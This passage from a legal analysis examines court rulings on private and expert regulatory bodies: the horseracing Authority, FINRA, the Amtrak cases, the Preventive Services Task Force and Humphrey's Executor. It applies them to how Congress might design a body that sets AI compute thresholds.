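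No other justice joined her. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton made the opposing argument in the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). He reasoned that if the Constitution forbids Congress, the President and the courts to trade powers among themselves, it must also forbid them to give unchecked power to an unelected outsider who cannot be impeached. This seems right for unchecked power. Sutton was more cautious about supervised power, writing that a private body must at least be subordinate. He left open the hard question of whether subordination is always enough, because both sides had assumed that it was.

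### How Congress repaired the horseracing law

Sutton was ruling on the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which has tested the doctrine more thoroughly than any other statute. At least 850 racehorses died of racing injuries in 2024. Until 2020, 38 separate state systems dealt with doping and track safety. Congress passed the Act that year, putting thoroughbred racing under national rules. The Act gave the main job to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that its founders had recently incorporated in Delaware. Five of the Authority's nine directors must come from outside the industry and four from within it. The industry pays the Authority's costs, and owners, trainers and jockeys must register with it and agree to obey its rules to take part in the races it covers.

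Under the original Act, the Authority drafted the rules and the FTC published them for comment. The FTC then had 60 days to decide whether a rule was "consistent" with the Act and with rules it had already approved. If it was, the FTC had to approve the rule, even if it thought the rule unwise. When some commenters objected to the Authority's proposed restrictions on the kinds of horseshoe allowed in races, the FTC told them that it had no power to question the Authority's view.

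Racing associations sued, and in November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down. The FTC had admitted that it could not review the Authority's policy choices, so the private body made the final decision on what the law would be. The FTC could only check whether the Authority's proposals complied with the statute, whereas the coal commission of 1940 could change a price it disagreed with.

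Congress responded within weeks by adding a sentence that allows the FTC to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules as it finds necessary or appropriate to further the purposes of the Act. Congress took the wording almost unchanged from the Maloney Act, an older law that governs private regulators in the securities industry. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit held that the amendment had cured the defect in rule-making. The Eighth Circuit and the Fifth Circuit itself agreed in 2024.

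The challengers have pointed to a gap the amendment left. The FTC must still approve any consistent rule the Authority proposes, even if it dislikes the policy, and must then begin its own rule-making to change it. That can take many months, during which people in racing would have to obey a rule the FTC opposes. Duncan replied that the FTC could adopt a rule postponing when the Authority's new rules take effect. The Sixth Circuit added that the 60 days run only from publication and that Congress set no deadline for publishing, so the FTC could hold a proposal back until its own version was ready. The court also expected the gap to shrink, because a new proposal must be consistent with every rule the FTC has approved, and those rules increasingly reflect the FTC's own policy.

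These answers are good enough for a court asked to strike down a whole statute, but they rely on an agency planning ahead to work around an awkward procedure. A similar law on AI thresholds could avoid this problem by letting the agency reject a proposal on policy grounds.

Texas raised a different objection after the 2025 ruling, which was that the FCC appoints the board of the telephone fund's administrator and approves its budget, while the FTC does neither for the Authority. Duncan accepted the contrast but thought it mattered much less than the FTC's final say over the content of the rules. So an agency apparently need not control a private body's board or budget if it controls the content of the body's rules. That would help an AI safety institute or standards organisation that wants to keep its own directors.

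The horsemen also objected that some of the Authority's directors and committee members come from racing. They argued that *Carter Coal* forbids regulation by anyone whose interests merely "may be" adverse to those of the people regulated. The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument because of the Act's conflict-of-interest rules. These bar anyone who has a financial interest in the covered horses, or sells goods or services for them, from serving as a director or independent committee member. They also bar such people's employees and close relatives. The horsemen's only evidence of bias was the members' biographies, which the trial judge found did not prove any financial interest. A private AI body with similar rules would probably survive a claim that it was unfair in principle, but it could still lose a particular case if a developer showed that a member with a financial interest in a rival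 had taken part.

### Who enforces the rules

The Authority also enforces its rules. For doping cases, the Act requires it to hire another private organisation, currently the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, which Drug Free Sport International operates. The unit investigates and brings charges. The accused can accept the charge or contest it before an arbitrator, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), and critics complain that the accused has little chance to gather evidence for the defence. Anyone penalised can then ask an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases for the FTC, to decide the matter afresh. The FTC may then take the case and do the same. The penalty normally applies in the meantime, though the judge or the FTC can suspend it.

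The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that this arrangement was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court told it and the two other appeals courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit reached the same conclusion, in an opinion by Judge Duncan. He wrote that investigating, searching, penalising and suing are all executive functions, that the Authority or its contractor can do all of them "without the FTC's involvement", and that review at the end comes too late to change who is in charge. He compared the scheme to a city that lets a club of car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and issue tickets, with the police department reviewing the fines afterwards; most people would say that the club was enforcing the speed limit.

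One of his examples concerned a veterinarian who forgot to clear out his trailer. Two weeks after a ban on a substance took effect, the Authority's investigators found two buckets of it there. He had bought it long before the ban and had not tried to use it on a horse. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. By June 2026 the Authority had listed more than 3,300 enforcement rulings. Many people who face a charge will settle rather than fight it through two further stages, and the FTC may never look at those cases.

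The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. It stressed that no penalty becomes final until the FTC has had a chance to review it, and that the agency can reverse any penalty after reviewing the evidence anew. It also relied on the 2022 amendment, under which the FTC could respond to an overzealous Authority by making rules that raised the burden of proof, shortened the time limit for bringing charges or gave suspects free legal help. The FTC could even require the Authority to ask permission before investigating anyone.

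Duncan thought the last of these rules would rewrite the statute. Congress had told the FTC, the Authority and the private enforcement unit to act "each within the scope of their powers and responsibilities", and it had given the power to investigate and issue subpoenas to the Authority. In the part of the Act on deceptive sales of horses, Congress let the Authority only recommend that the FTC act, so it knew how to put the agency in charge when it wanted to.

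The government's lawyers had a fairly strong answer. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that Congress also told the Authority to propose rules about its "investigatory powers", its subpoenas and its disciplinary hearings. Those rules take effect only if the FTC approves them, and the FTC may modify them. When the FTC tightens the rules on investigations, it is therefore using a power that Congress expressly gave it. The argument is weaker for lawsuits, which are not among the subjects the brief lists. The Act allows the Authority to ask a federal court for an injunction and gives the FTC no part in the decision.

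In December 2025 the FTC took control of the Authority's most alarming powers. It approved a rule, proposed by the Authority itself, that requires the FTC's consent before the Authority issues a subpoena or files a civil suit. The Authority said it had never done either. On Duncan's reasoning the rule cannot save the Act, because an agency may not change how Congress divided responsibilities.

Oklahoma and the other challengers in the Sixth Circuit tried to strengthen this point with *Whitman*, the air-quality case in which the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot cure an invalid delegation by limiting itself. The Sixth Circuit persuasively distinguished *Whitman*, where the complaint was that Congress had given the agency too much power, and a promise by the agency to use less of it was irrelevant. Here the complaint is that the FTC has too little power over a private body. If Congress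 gave the FTC the power to restrain the Authority, the FTC is not curing a defect when it uses that power, because the statute provided for that control from the start. The outcome therefore depends on whether Congress did give the FTC that power, and the two courts read the Act differently on that question.

The two courts also disagreed about what the challengers had to prove. Both heard facial challenges, which claim that a law is invalid in every application. The challengers therefore had to show that no circumstances exist in which the enforcement provisions would be valid. The Sixth Circuit thought such circumstances were easy to imagine. For example, if film of a race shows a jockey striking a horse too many times with the riding crop, the Authority can bring a case without a search or subpoena. The FTC can watch the same film and decide for itself, so the Authority's decision is in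 practice a recommendation, as Sauer and colleagues put it.

Duncan answered that the horsemen were complaining about who holds the enforcement power, and that this defect is present every time anyone uses the power. Some constitutional defects are of that kind, and the Sixth Circuit itself gave the example of an invalidly appointed official, who may not exercise power even modestly. But the enforcement provisions have such a defect only if later review never makes a private enforcer subordinate, and the crop case is a reason to doubt that.

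On balance, the Sixth Circuit has the stronger argument about facial challenges. A private investigator's search of somebody's barn is serious, and no later hearing can undo it. The jockey on film has lost much less. Still, even the jockey's penalty can begin before any official has looked at the case, whereas the private company's figures for the telephone fund have no effect until the FCC adopts them. The jockey's case would be a better example for the government if penalties waited for review.

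A court could also strike down only the Authority's power to sue. The Sixth Circuit declined to rule on that power separately because the Authority had never used it and the challengers had attacked the enforcement scheme as a whole. The court acknowledged that lawsuits by private enforcers raise difficult questions but noted that, at times in American history, private lawyers regularly conducted criminal prosecutions.

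### The securities industry and the timing of review

Both courts compared the Authority with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Duncan said he was expressing no opinion on FINRA, and he listed several powers that the SEC has and the FTC lacks. Those differences matter because Congress copied the Maloney Act, which governs the SEC's supervision of FINRA, when it wrote the horseracing law. A ruling against the Authority might otherwise seem to threaten a system that has regulated stockbrokers for decades.

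| Power of the agency | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Change or cancel the private body's rules | Yes | Yes, since the amendment of 2022 |
| Review its penalties afresh | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate and enforce the rules itself | Yes | No |
| Sue for an injunction | Yes, and FINRA may not | No, only the Authority may |
| Remove its directors | Yes, for cause | No |
| End its role as a regulator | Yes | No |

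The power to end FINRA's role is probably the most valuable of these, because it lets the SEC threaten to replace FINRA. The FTC can't make that threat, because Congress named the Authority in the statute and only the Authority's own board can dismiss its directors. The Sixth Circuit, however, could point to a long line of decisions upholding the securities system, in which judges relied on the SEC's control over the rules and its fresh review of penalties, powers the FTC also has. Duncan replied that the challengers in those cases had objected to private rule-making, and that none of the courts had considered a claim about private executive power.

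The D.C. Circuit considered a private body's power to expel a member in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA had accused Alpine, a brokerage firm, of repeatedly breaking an earlier FINRA order, and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Federal law in effect requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, so expulsion would have closed the business at once. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC afterwards, but that review would have been an "academic exercise", in words the Sixth Circuit quotes, because Alpine would have had no business left to save.

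The court held that Alpine was likely to win on this point and forbade FINRA to expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. It let the proceeding itself continue because Alpine had not shown that the hearing alone would cause it irreparable harm, which an emergency order requires. Judge Justin Walker would have halted the proceeding too, because he thought FINRA was probably exercising executive power that belongs to the government.

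*Alpine* suggests a more workable test than either court applied to horseracing. Review after the event is often good enough, because an agency can refund a fine with little lasting harm, but not when the private body's decision does damage that a refund cannot repair. A 14-month ban that starts immediately may come close to doing such damage to a veterinarian with no other income, and he could raise the point in his own case without asking a court to strike down the whole Act. The Sixth Circuit expressly left such claims open.

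The same reasoning would apply to a private body that checked AI models against a threshold. If its finding stopped a developer from releasing a model, and rivals released theirs during the appeal, a later reversal by the agency might help the developer very little. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the agency to confirm the finding before it took effect and by giving emergency power only to the agency. This would be slower, which is a serious concern for a law meant to stop dangerous releases, but an official can sign an urgent order in a day.

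The horseracing dispute is before the Supreme Court again. In May 2026, Oklahoma and its allies petitioned for review of the Sixth Circuit's ruling. In August, the Authority and the government filed separate petitions for review of the Fifth Circuit's. Sauer and colleagues asked the justices to take the Fifth Circuit case and hold Oklahoma's petition until they decide that case, because the courts disagree only about enforcement and Oklahoma also wants to reopen the settled question of rule-making. According to the Congressional Research Service, the petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026. The Eighth Circuit, which had upheld the enforcement provisions over a partial dissent in 2024, had not issued a new decision by August.

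The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold in the meantime. FBT Gibbons reported that, as of July 2026, the Authority could still enforce its rules in Texas, but separate litigation prevented it from doing so in Louisiana and West Virginia.

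## The Amtrak case: whether a body counts as government

Congress created Amtrak, the national passenger railway, in 1970, told it to operate for profit, and declared that it was not a government agency. But in 2008 Congress let Amtrak help write standards that affected the freight railroads whose tracks it uses. The freight railroads sued, and the courts took about seven years to decide how much of the arrangement was lawful.

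### What depends on the label

A public body may make binding rules on its own authority if Congress gives it an intelligible principle to follow, and courts seldom find that Congress has failed to do so. A private body must be subordinate to a public agency. A body that wants to act alone is therefore better off being public, but public status also brings duties. A public body must respect free speech, for example, and the Constitution may dictate who appoints its leaders.

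Challengers can therefore attack a body under either label, though not easily under both at once. In the horseracing litigation, Gulf Coast Racing argued that the Authority's directors held office unlawfully because the Authority was part of the government. The horsemen, whose case assumed that the Authority was private, called this argument "fundamentally incompatible" with theirs.

In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot settle whether a body counts as government simply by declaring the answer. Michael Lebron, an artist, had rented a billboard in New York's Penn Station for two months, but Amtrak rejected his display because it was political. He sued under the First Amendment, which protects speech against the government but not against private companies. In its defense, Amtrak cited the statute that said it was not an agency.

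Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for eight justices, ruled against Amtrak. He held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law, did so to further governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Amtrak met all three conditions, and the President directly appointed six of its nine directors at the time. Scalia contrasted it with Comsat, a satellite company that Congress set up in 1962, where the President chose only three of 15 directors. The authority must be permanent because a private company does not necessarily become part of the government when the government temporarily holds its shares.

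Scalia accepted that the label has some effect. Congress can decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act applies to a corporation, or whether people can sue it as they would any other company, but not whether citizens have constitutional rights against it. The Court reasoned that otherwise a state could bring back racially segregated trains by running them through a company it owned. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, mainly because Lebron had told the lower courts that Amtrak was private.

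### Standards for late trains

Amtrak runs most of its trains on tracks that freight railroads own. Since 1973 the law has given passenger trains preference over freight, but delays continued. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), an agency within the Department of Transportation, to jointly develop standards for the quality of passenger service, including punctuality. They had to consult the freight railroads, among others. If they had not finished within 180 days, anyone involved in developing the standards could ask another federal body, the Surface Transportation Board, to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision would be binding.

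Amtrak and the FRA agreed on standards in 2010 without an arbitrator. Trains had to be punctual 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the route and the year. Delays attributed to the host railroad could not exceed 900 minutes per 10,000 train-miles, or an average of 45 minutes per trip on a 500-mile route. Amtrak's own conductors decided who was responsible for each delay.

The standards affected the freight railroads indirectly. Amtrak and the railroads had to write them into their contracts "to the extent practicable". If trains fell short of the standards for two consecutive quarters, the Board could investigate. If the Board traced the delays to a railroad's failure to give passenger trains preference, it could make that railroad pay damages to Amtrak.

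Justice Samuel Alito wrote that railroads had "powerful incentives to obey" because obedience reduced their risk of liability. This was a better answer than the government's earlier argument that Amtrak was merely helping to measure its own performance. Alito's reasoning would probably also cover an AI committee that published a "voluntary" test score, if a developer that failed the test faced an official investigation and possible damages.

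### Private in 2013, public in 2015

The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight companies, lost before the trial judge in 2012 but won in the D.C. Circuit the next year. The appeals court relied on Congress's statements that Amtrak was not an agency and should operate for profit. It also considered why the law distinguishes public from private bodies. According to Railway Age's *Examining the DOT v. AAR Supreme Court decision regarding Amtrak*, the judges thought that giving government power to private parties weakens democratic accountability, and that agencies are supposed to seek the public good while companies seek profit. They noted that Amtrak competes with the freight railroads for scarce track, though not for customers.

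Once the court had classified Amtrak as private, the scheme was very hard to defend. Unlike the coal commission in *Adkins*, the FRA did not have the final say. It was Amtrak's equal partner, and an arbitrator could overrule it.

In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this ruling could not stand. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the "practical reality of federal control and supervision" outweighs what Congress calls a corporation. The Secretary of Transportation held all of Amtrak's preferred stock and most of its common stock, and also sat on its board. The President appointed seven other directors with the Senate's consent and, as the executive branch understood the law, could dismiss them at will. The Secretary and these seven directors chose the ninth member, Amtrak's president.

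Kennedy then looked at what Amtrak did and who paid for it. Congress had given it public aims, such as reduced fares for disabled and elderly passengers, and had even required a route between Louisiana and Florida. Amtrak had to report to Congress and the President every year and have an inspector general. It had received more than $41 billion in federal subsidies over 43 years. The Court concluded that Amtrak was governmental for the purposes of this case.

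This list is longer than the three conditions in *Lebron*, and it is not clear how much the additions matter. Scalia had said that a corporation meeting those three conditions is part of the government, but he did not say that a corporation missing one must be private. According to the Congressional Research Service, some courts have since also considered other factors.

The Fifth Circuit followed *Lebron* in the horseracing case. Duncan found that the Authority met none of the conditions. Its founders had incorporated it under Delaware law before Congress acted, they had set it up as a private association concerned with their own industry, and the government had no part in choosing its board. The findings about its creation and its board seem right. The finding about its purpose is the least convincing, since Congress was about to have the Authority write national rules.

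Gulf Coast wanted the court to ask instead whether the directors held continuing posts with significant government power. It warned that under *Lebron* Congress could give all executive power to a private corporation and escape the rules on appointments. Duncan replied that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this. Congress can therefore choose whether a body that sets AI thresholds is public or private. If it recognises an existing non-profit that chooses its own directors, the body will probably be private and need an agency to oversee it. If it creates a new corporation and has the President appoint most of the directors, the body will almost certainly be public.

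### What Alito and Thomas added

Kennedy's opinion left several questions to the lower court, including whether Amtrak could lawfully regulate its own industry. Alito joined the opinion but wrote separately to warn that Amtrak's public status raised new problems. "Liberty requires accountability", he wrote, arguing that a government can regulate without taking the blame when it passes off its own operation as a private company.

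Alito was most concerned about the arbitrator. If the arbitrator could be a private person, Congress had let a private person make law, which he considered plainly unconstitutional. The government suggested reading the statute to require a public arbitrator. Alito answered that a public arbitrator who made binding decisions without a supervisor would probably have to be appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and the statute provided for neither. In his view, no final rule should appear "unless a Presidential appointee has at least signed off on it".

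Nobody had ever appointed an arbitrator, but Alito thought the railroads could still object to the arbitration provision. The threat of arbitration was meant to push Amtrak and the FRA into a compromise, so it could have shaped the 2010 standards anyway. This argument is persuasive because an agency that expects to lose a binding arbitration will concede more in negotiations than one that can refuse.

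Justice Clarence Thomas agreed only with the result. He thought that making general rules for private conduct is legislative work that Congress must do itself, so Amtrak could not do it, whether governmental or private. Even under the existing, looser test, he argued, being governmental was not enough for Amtrak to use government power, because the President also had to control it adequately.

Thomas also criticized *Currin v. Wallace*, the 1939 case about the tobacco growers' vote. In 1983 the Court had held that Congress may not reserve a veto over executive decisions. Thomas reasoned that the growers' power to refuse was much the same as that veto, and concluded that *Currin* no longer had any force. No other justice joined him, and lower courts still cite *Currin*.

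### A public body with a stake in the outcome

When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit, the railroads conceded that Amtrak was governmental but argued that the scheme was still unfair. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016). She reasoned that the 2008 law violated due process because it gave Amtrak, a self-interested body, regulatory authority over its competitors.

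She took her first premise from *Carter Coal*, which she read as based mainly on the coal producers' self-interest. If so, it makes no difference whether the self-interested regulator is a coal company or a government-controlled corporation.

The government relied on a 1979 decision about a member of the Federal Trade Commission who had publicly called for limits on television advertising aimed at children. When the Commission later proposed such limits, advertisers tried to have the commissioner disqualified. The D.C. Circuit refused, because rule-makers may hold strong views on policy. It required clear and convincing evidence of "an unalterably closed mind" to disqualify one. Brown distinguished a prior opinion from a financial stake. On her view, a scientist who had campaigned for strict AI thresholds could help set them, but an executive whose company would gain from them might not be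 able to.

The trial judge had thought political accountability would restrain Amtrak. Brown conceded that members of Congress may legislate in their own financial interest and that voters are expected to deal with it. But the framers designed their checks for Congress, the President and the courts, and she thought those checks fitted administrators "like outsized hand-me-downs". Her objection seems fair, since nobody votes for Amtrak's board.

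Brown found Amtrak's self-interest in the statute. Congress had told Amtrak to "maximize its revenues" and had let its officers earn more than their peers at other railroads in any year when Amtrak received no federal assistance. The government replied that Amtrak also had public duties. Brown pointed out that ordinary companies pursue profit even though they must obey the Clean Air Act. More importantly, the government could not name a duty that stopped Amtrak from pursuing profit when it wrote these standards.

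*Friedman v. Rogers* (1979) was a harder precedent for her. Texas reserved a majority of the seats on its optometry board for members of a professional association that excluded optometrists whose business practices broke its ethical rules. The excluded optometrists complained of bias, but the Supreme Court held that they had no constitutional right to a board sympathetic to their commercial practices. The board's members presumably competed with at least some of the people they regulated, so due process cannot always forbid professionals from regulating others in the same trade.

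The court also held that the arbitrator's appointment was invalid. According to the summary in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *DOT v AAR* (2017), the arbitrator would have acted as a "principal officer", whom the President must appoint and the Senate must confirm, so the Surface Transportation Board could not make the appointment alone.

### Why removing the arbitrator was enough

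Back in the trial court, both sides agreed to cancel the 2010 standards but disagreed about the statute. The government wanted to remove only the arbitrator, but the trial judge struck down the whole process by which Amtrak and the FRA wrote standards together.

The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018). Judge Patricia Millett reasoned that the defect required both self-interest and the power to impose Amtrak's wishes on its competitors. Amtrak could do that only by persuading an arbitrator to overrule the FRA. Without the arbitrator, no standard could take effect unless the FRA agreed. Millett observed that interested parties try to persuade agencies all the time, and that taking part in rule-making is not the same as regulating.

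Judge David Tatel thought his colleagues had rewritten the 2016 ruling. On his reading, the problem was Amtrak's participation in developing the standards, whether or not anyone used the arbitrator. Brown's opinion gave him some support, since she had written that government oversight would not have made the coal producers' power lawful. But in a footnote she accepted earlier schemes in which an agency and a self-interested group had acted together, and explained that the arbitrator made this one different. Millett relied on that footnote. Tatel may have the more natural reading of the opinion as a whole, but Millett's rule fits better with *Adkins*, where the Supreme Court accepted a role for self-interested coal boards.

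Tatel also doubted that the FRA was neutral, since it and Amtrak were both on the government's side and the FRA had no instruction to look after freight railroads. Millett answered that the agency only had to be able to stop Amtrak from serving itself, not to represent the freight railroads. On this reasoning, an agency whose mission is to promote the American AI industry could probably still supervise a committee of AI companies.

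The remedy left Amtrak and the FRA with no tie-breaker, though they still had to develop standards "jointly". Each could therefore block the other, and Millett admitted that negotiations might be harder. She expected them to manage because they had worked together for almost half a century. A new AI committee and its agency would have no such history, and a deadlock could leave an obsolete threshold in force for years. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency decide alone when the two disagree.

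The three defects in the 2008 scheme are easy to confuse because the arbitrator made all of them worse. They have different remedies:

| Defect | Does making the body public cure it? | What else would cure it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule-maker is private | Yes | An agency with power to approve, change or reject its rules |
| The rule-maker has a financial stake | No | A neutral agency with power to refuse, or rules that exclude people with a stake |
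| Nobody supervises the tie-breaker | No, because a public arbitrator still needs a valid appointment | Removing the tie-breaker, or letting the agency decide |

### A committee of leading AI firms

Suppose Congress creates an AI standards committee of nine members, all appointed by the President, and reserves six seats for employees of the largest developers. The committee sets the compute threshold above which a developer must pay for outside testing. The committee would very likely count as public under *Lebron*, so the requirement that private bodies have a supervisor would not apply to it.

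The committee could still lose a challenge based on self-interest. If it lowered the threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, smaller companies would have to pay for tests that the largest firms had already bought, and some might give up. Unlike Amtrak, the committee itself would earn nothing, so a challenger would have to point to the members' salaries and shares. That should be enough if the statute reserves a majority of seats for the firms that stand to gain, although the government would cite *Friedman*. The challenger would not have to show that those firms shared customers with the companies they regulated. Amtrak and the freight railroads competed only for track, and AI developers that sell to different markets may still compete for the same chips.

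The Fifth Circuit's rejection of the horsemen's due process claim shows how Congress might keep people with industry knowledge on such a committee. The horsemen objected that the Act's conflict-of-interest rules covered financial interests in horses but not in racetracks, and that some members had past interests in the sport. Judge Duncan found these objections insufficient without proof of an actual financial interest.

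The two rulings are consistent. Congress wrote Amtrak's profit motive into the statute, so the railroads did not have to prove it. In the horseracing law, Congress wrote rules to keep such motives out, and the challengers had to show that the rules had failed. An AI committee with seats for "experts in training large models", and a ban on current employees and shareholders of developers, would look much more like the Authority than like Amtrak. It could still include engineers who had left a developer and sold their shares, and few people have this expertise without having worked for a developer.

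Congress could also keep the firms' employees on the committee and let an agency make the final decision. On Millett's reasoning, due process would then allow even members with an obvious stake to propose the threshold. But due process protects people whose liberty or property a rule restricts. If the leading firms persuaded the agency to set the threshold too high to cover their own dangerous models, no competitor would have lost anything, and the public would probably have no due process claim. Anyone challenging the threshold would have to attack the agency's reasons for accepting it.

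## Appointing and removing the members of an expert body

Suppose Congress fills the AI board with scientists who have no stake in any developer, makes their thresholds binding, and forbids the President to dismiss them for choosing a threshold he dislikes. Congress designed federal agencies in roughly this way for about ninety years, but since June 2026 the design has almost certainly been unconstitutional for a body of this kind. The board could probably be independent of the President only if its thresholds did not bind developers.

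### Principal and inferior officers

The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the Constitution, covers every officer of the United States, meaning anyone who holds a continuing federal post with significant legal authority. The President must nominate principal officers, such as the Secretary of State, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers. The Clause does not cover ordinary employees, because they lack significant authority.

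Members of a purely advisory panel are not officers, but they become officers if Congress makes their advice binding, even when they serve part-time and without pay.

An officer can do very important work and still be an inferior officer rather than a principal one, because the distinction depends on supervision. In 1997 Justice Antonin Scalia defined inferior officers as those whose work is "directed and supervised at some level" by people whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. If the members of a nine-expert board are principal officers, the Senate must confirm all nine, which can take a long time.

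*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) made the test more exact by requiring that a superior in the executive branch be able to review an inferior officer's final decisions. Review by an ordinary court does not meet this requirement. The case concerned administrative patent judges, who can cancel existing patents. The head of a department appointed them, as if they were inferior officers, but nobody above them in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Supreme Court gave that power to the Director of the Patent and Trademark Office, who need not review every case. The patent judges kept their protection against dismissal without cause.

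### The task force whose advice binds insurers

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force is the closest existing counterpart to a board of AI experts that sets binding rules. It has 16 seats for volunteers, mostly doctors and researchers, who serve staggered four-year terms. They review the evidence on a screening test or preventive medicine, publish a draft for comment, and vote on a letter grade. The grades were only advice until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover any service with an A or B at no cost to the patient. More than 40 services have an A or B, including screening for lung cancer and statins to reduce the risk of heart disease.

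Braidwood Management, a wellness business with about 70 employees, objected to the coverage rules, arguing that the members were principal officers whom the Senate had never confirmed. The Fifth Circuit agreed. Congress had said that members "shall be independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure", and the court did not see how they could be independent while a politician supervised them.

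In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh found that the Health Secretary controls the expert body's members partly through the power to dismiss them at will. The Secretary has this power because the power to appoint normally includes the power to dismiss. Congress can take it away only with very clear language, and the word "independent" is not clear enough.

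The Secretary can also stop a grade from taking effect. Insurers do not have to follow a new recommendation for at least a year, and during that time the Secretary can ask the members to withdraw it, replace those who refuse, and ask again. Kavanaugh held that the Secretary can also block the recommendation directly, under a general power to supervise the Public Health Service, which houses the Task Force.

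Kavanaugh compared the members with three earlier groups whom the Court had classed as inferior officers:

| Officers | Dismissal | Review by a superior |
|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard appeal judges (1997) | At will | Yes |
| Members of the board that oversees company auditors (2010) | At will, after the Court removed their protection | Incomplete, since the board could take some enforcement steps largely on its own |
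| Patent judges (2021) | Only for cause | Yes, after the Court added it |
| Task Force members (2025) | At will | Yes |

The opinion is weakest in its treatment of the word "independent". Kavanaugh took it to mean independent of the universities, hospitals and professional associations that members come from, which is a strained reading of a sentence that goes on to mention political pressure. His alternative reading is better. It has members form their own view before the Secretary decides whether it becomes binding, much as agency heads review the decisions of administrative judges. But members who can lose their posts over a vote are less free than judges who risk only a reversal, and Kavanaugh himself relied on the fear of dismissal as a means of control.

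Braidwood also pointed out that the Secretary cannot order the Task Force to give an A or B rating. Kavanaugh replied that a superior need only be able to block a binding decision, because insurers remain free to decide for themselves when the Task Force gives neither rating. He added that a Secretary could in some circumstances replace reluctant members. The same reasoning would allow an AI board whose superior could veto a stricter threshold but could not directly demand one.

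The three dissenters, led by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought Congress must speak clearly when it lets a department head appoint inferior officers, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Price of Preserving Preventive Services Coverage* (2025). To find that the Secretary had this power, the majority had to combine a 1999 statute that allowed the director of a health agency to "convene" the Task Force with a 1966 reorganisation plan that transferred the functions of such officials to the Secretary. An AI law could avoid the dissenters' objection by stating that the Secretary appoints the board.

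### What the Secretary did with this control

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has since used these powers to exert considerable control over the Task Force without a veto. By May 2026 it had not met for more than a year because Kennedy had cancelled its meetings, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy fires heads of key preventive health panel*. He had also not filled the seats of five members whose terms had ended in December. Scientific American reported that he called the Task Force "lackadaisical and negligent" at a Senate hearing. On 21 April his department published a call for nominations and withdrew it the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kennedy to Seek New Preventive Services Panel Members This Week* (2026).

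In letters dated 11 May, Kennedy dismissed the chair, John Wong, and the vice chair, Esa Davis. He wrote that immediate dismissal would prevent doubts about whether the panel's later decisions were valid (HealthDay, *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders of Major U.S. Health Task Force*, 2026). Half of the seats were by then empty (Luhby, *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul*). In July the department was preparing to name eight new members and planned to let the panel meet in late August (Cunningham, *RFK Jr. targets key health panel that decides free medical screenings*, 2026).

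One can argue, on grounds of accountability, that a Secretary whom voters can indirectly punish should be able to replace the members of a complacent panel. This argument supports vetoing a panel's recommendation better than it supports cancelling its meeting, because people can criticise a Secretary for rejecting a recommendation, but few notice the recommendations a panel never made.

An idle AI board would probably do more harm than an idle medical one, because a compute threshold goes out of date faster than most advice on cancer screening. A Secretary who opposed AI regulation could keep an obsolete threshold in force for years by never letting the board meet. Congress could make this harder by setting a deadline, enforceable in court, for the board to review the threshold.

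### The end of Humphrey's Executor

Congress clearly tried to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal, but not members of the Task Force. The 1914 statute let the President dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Commission's five members serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party.

The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who stood in the way of the New Deal, and after Humphrey's death his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled for the executor on the same day it struck down the poultry code in *Schechter*. It reasoned that the commissioners did "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work and held no executive power. Congress then created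 a series of independent agencies.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won before a trial judge, who considered *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) binding. On 29 June 2026 six Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

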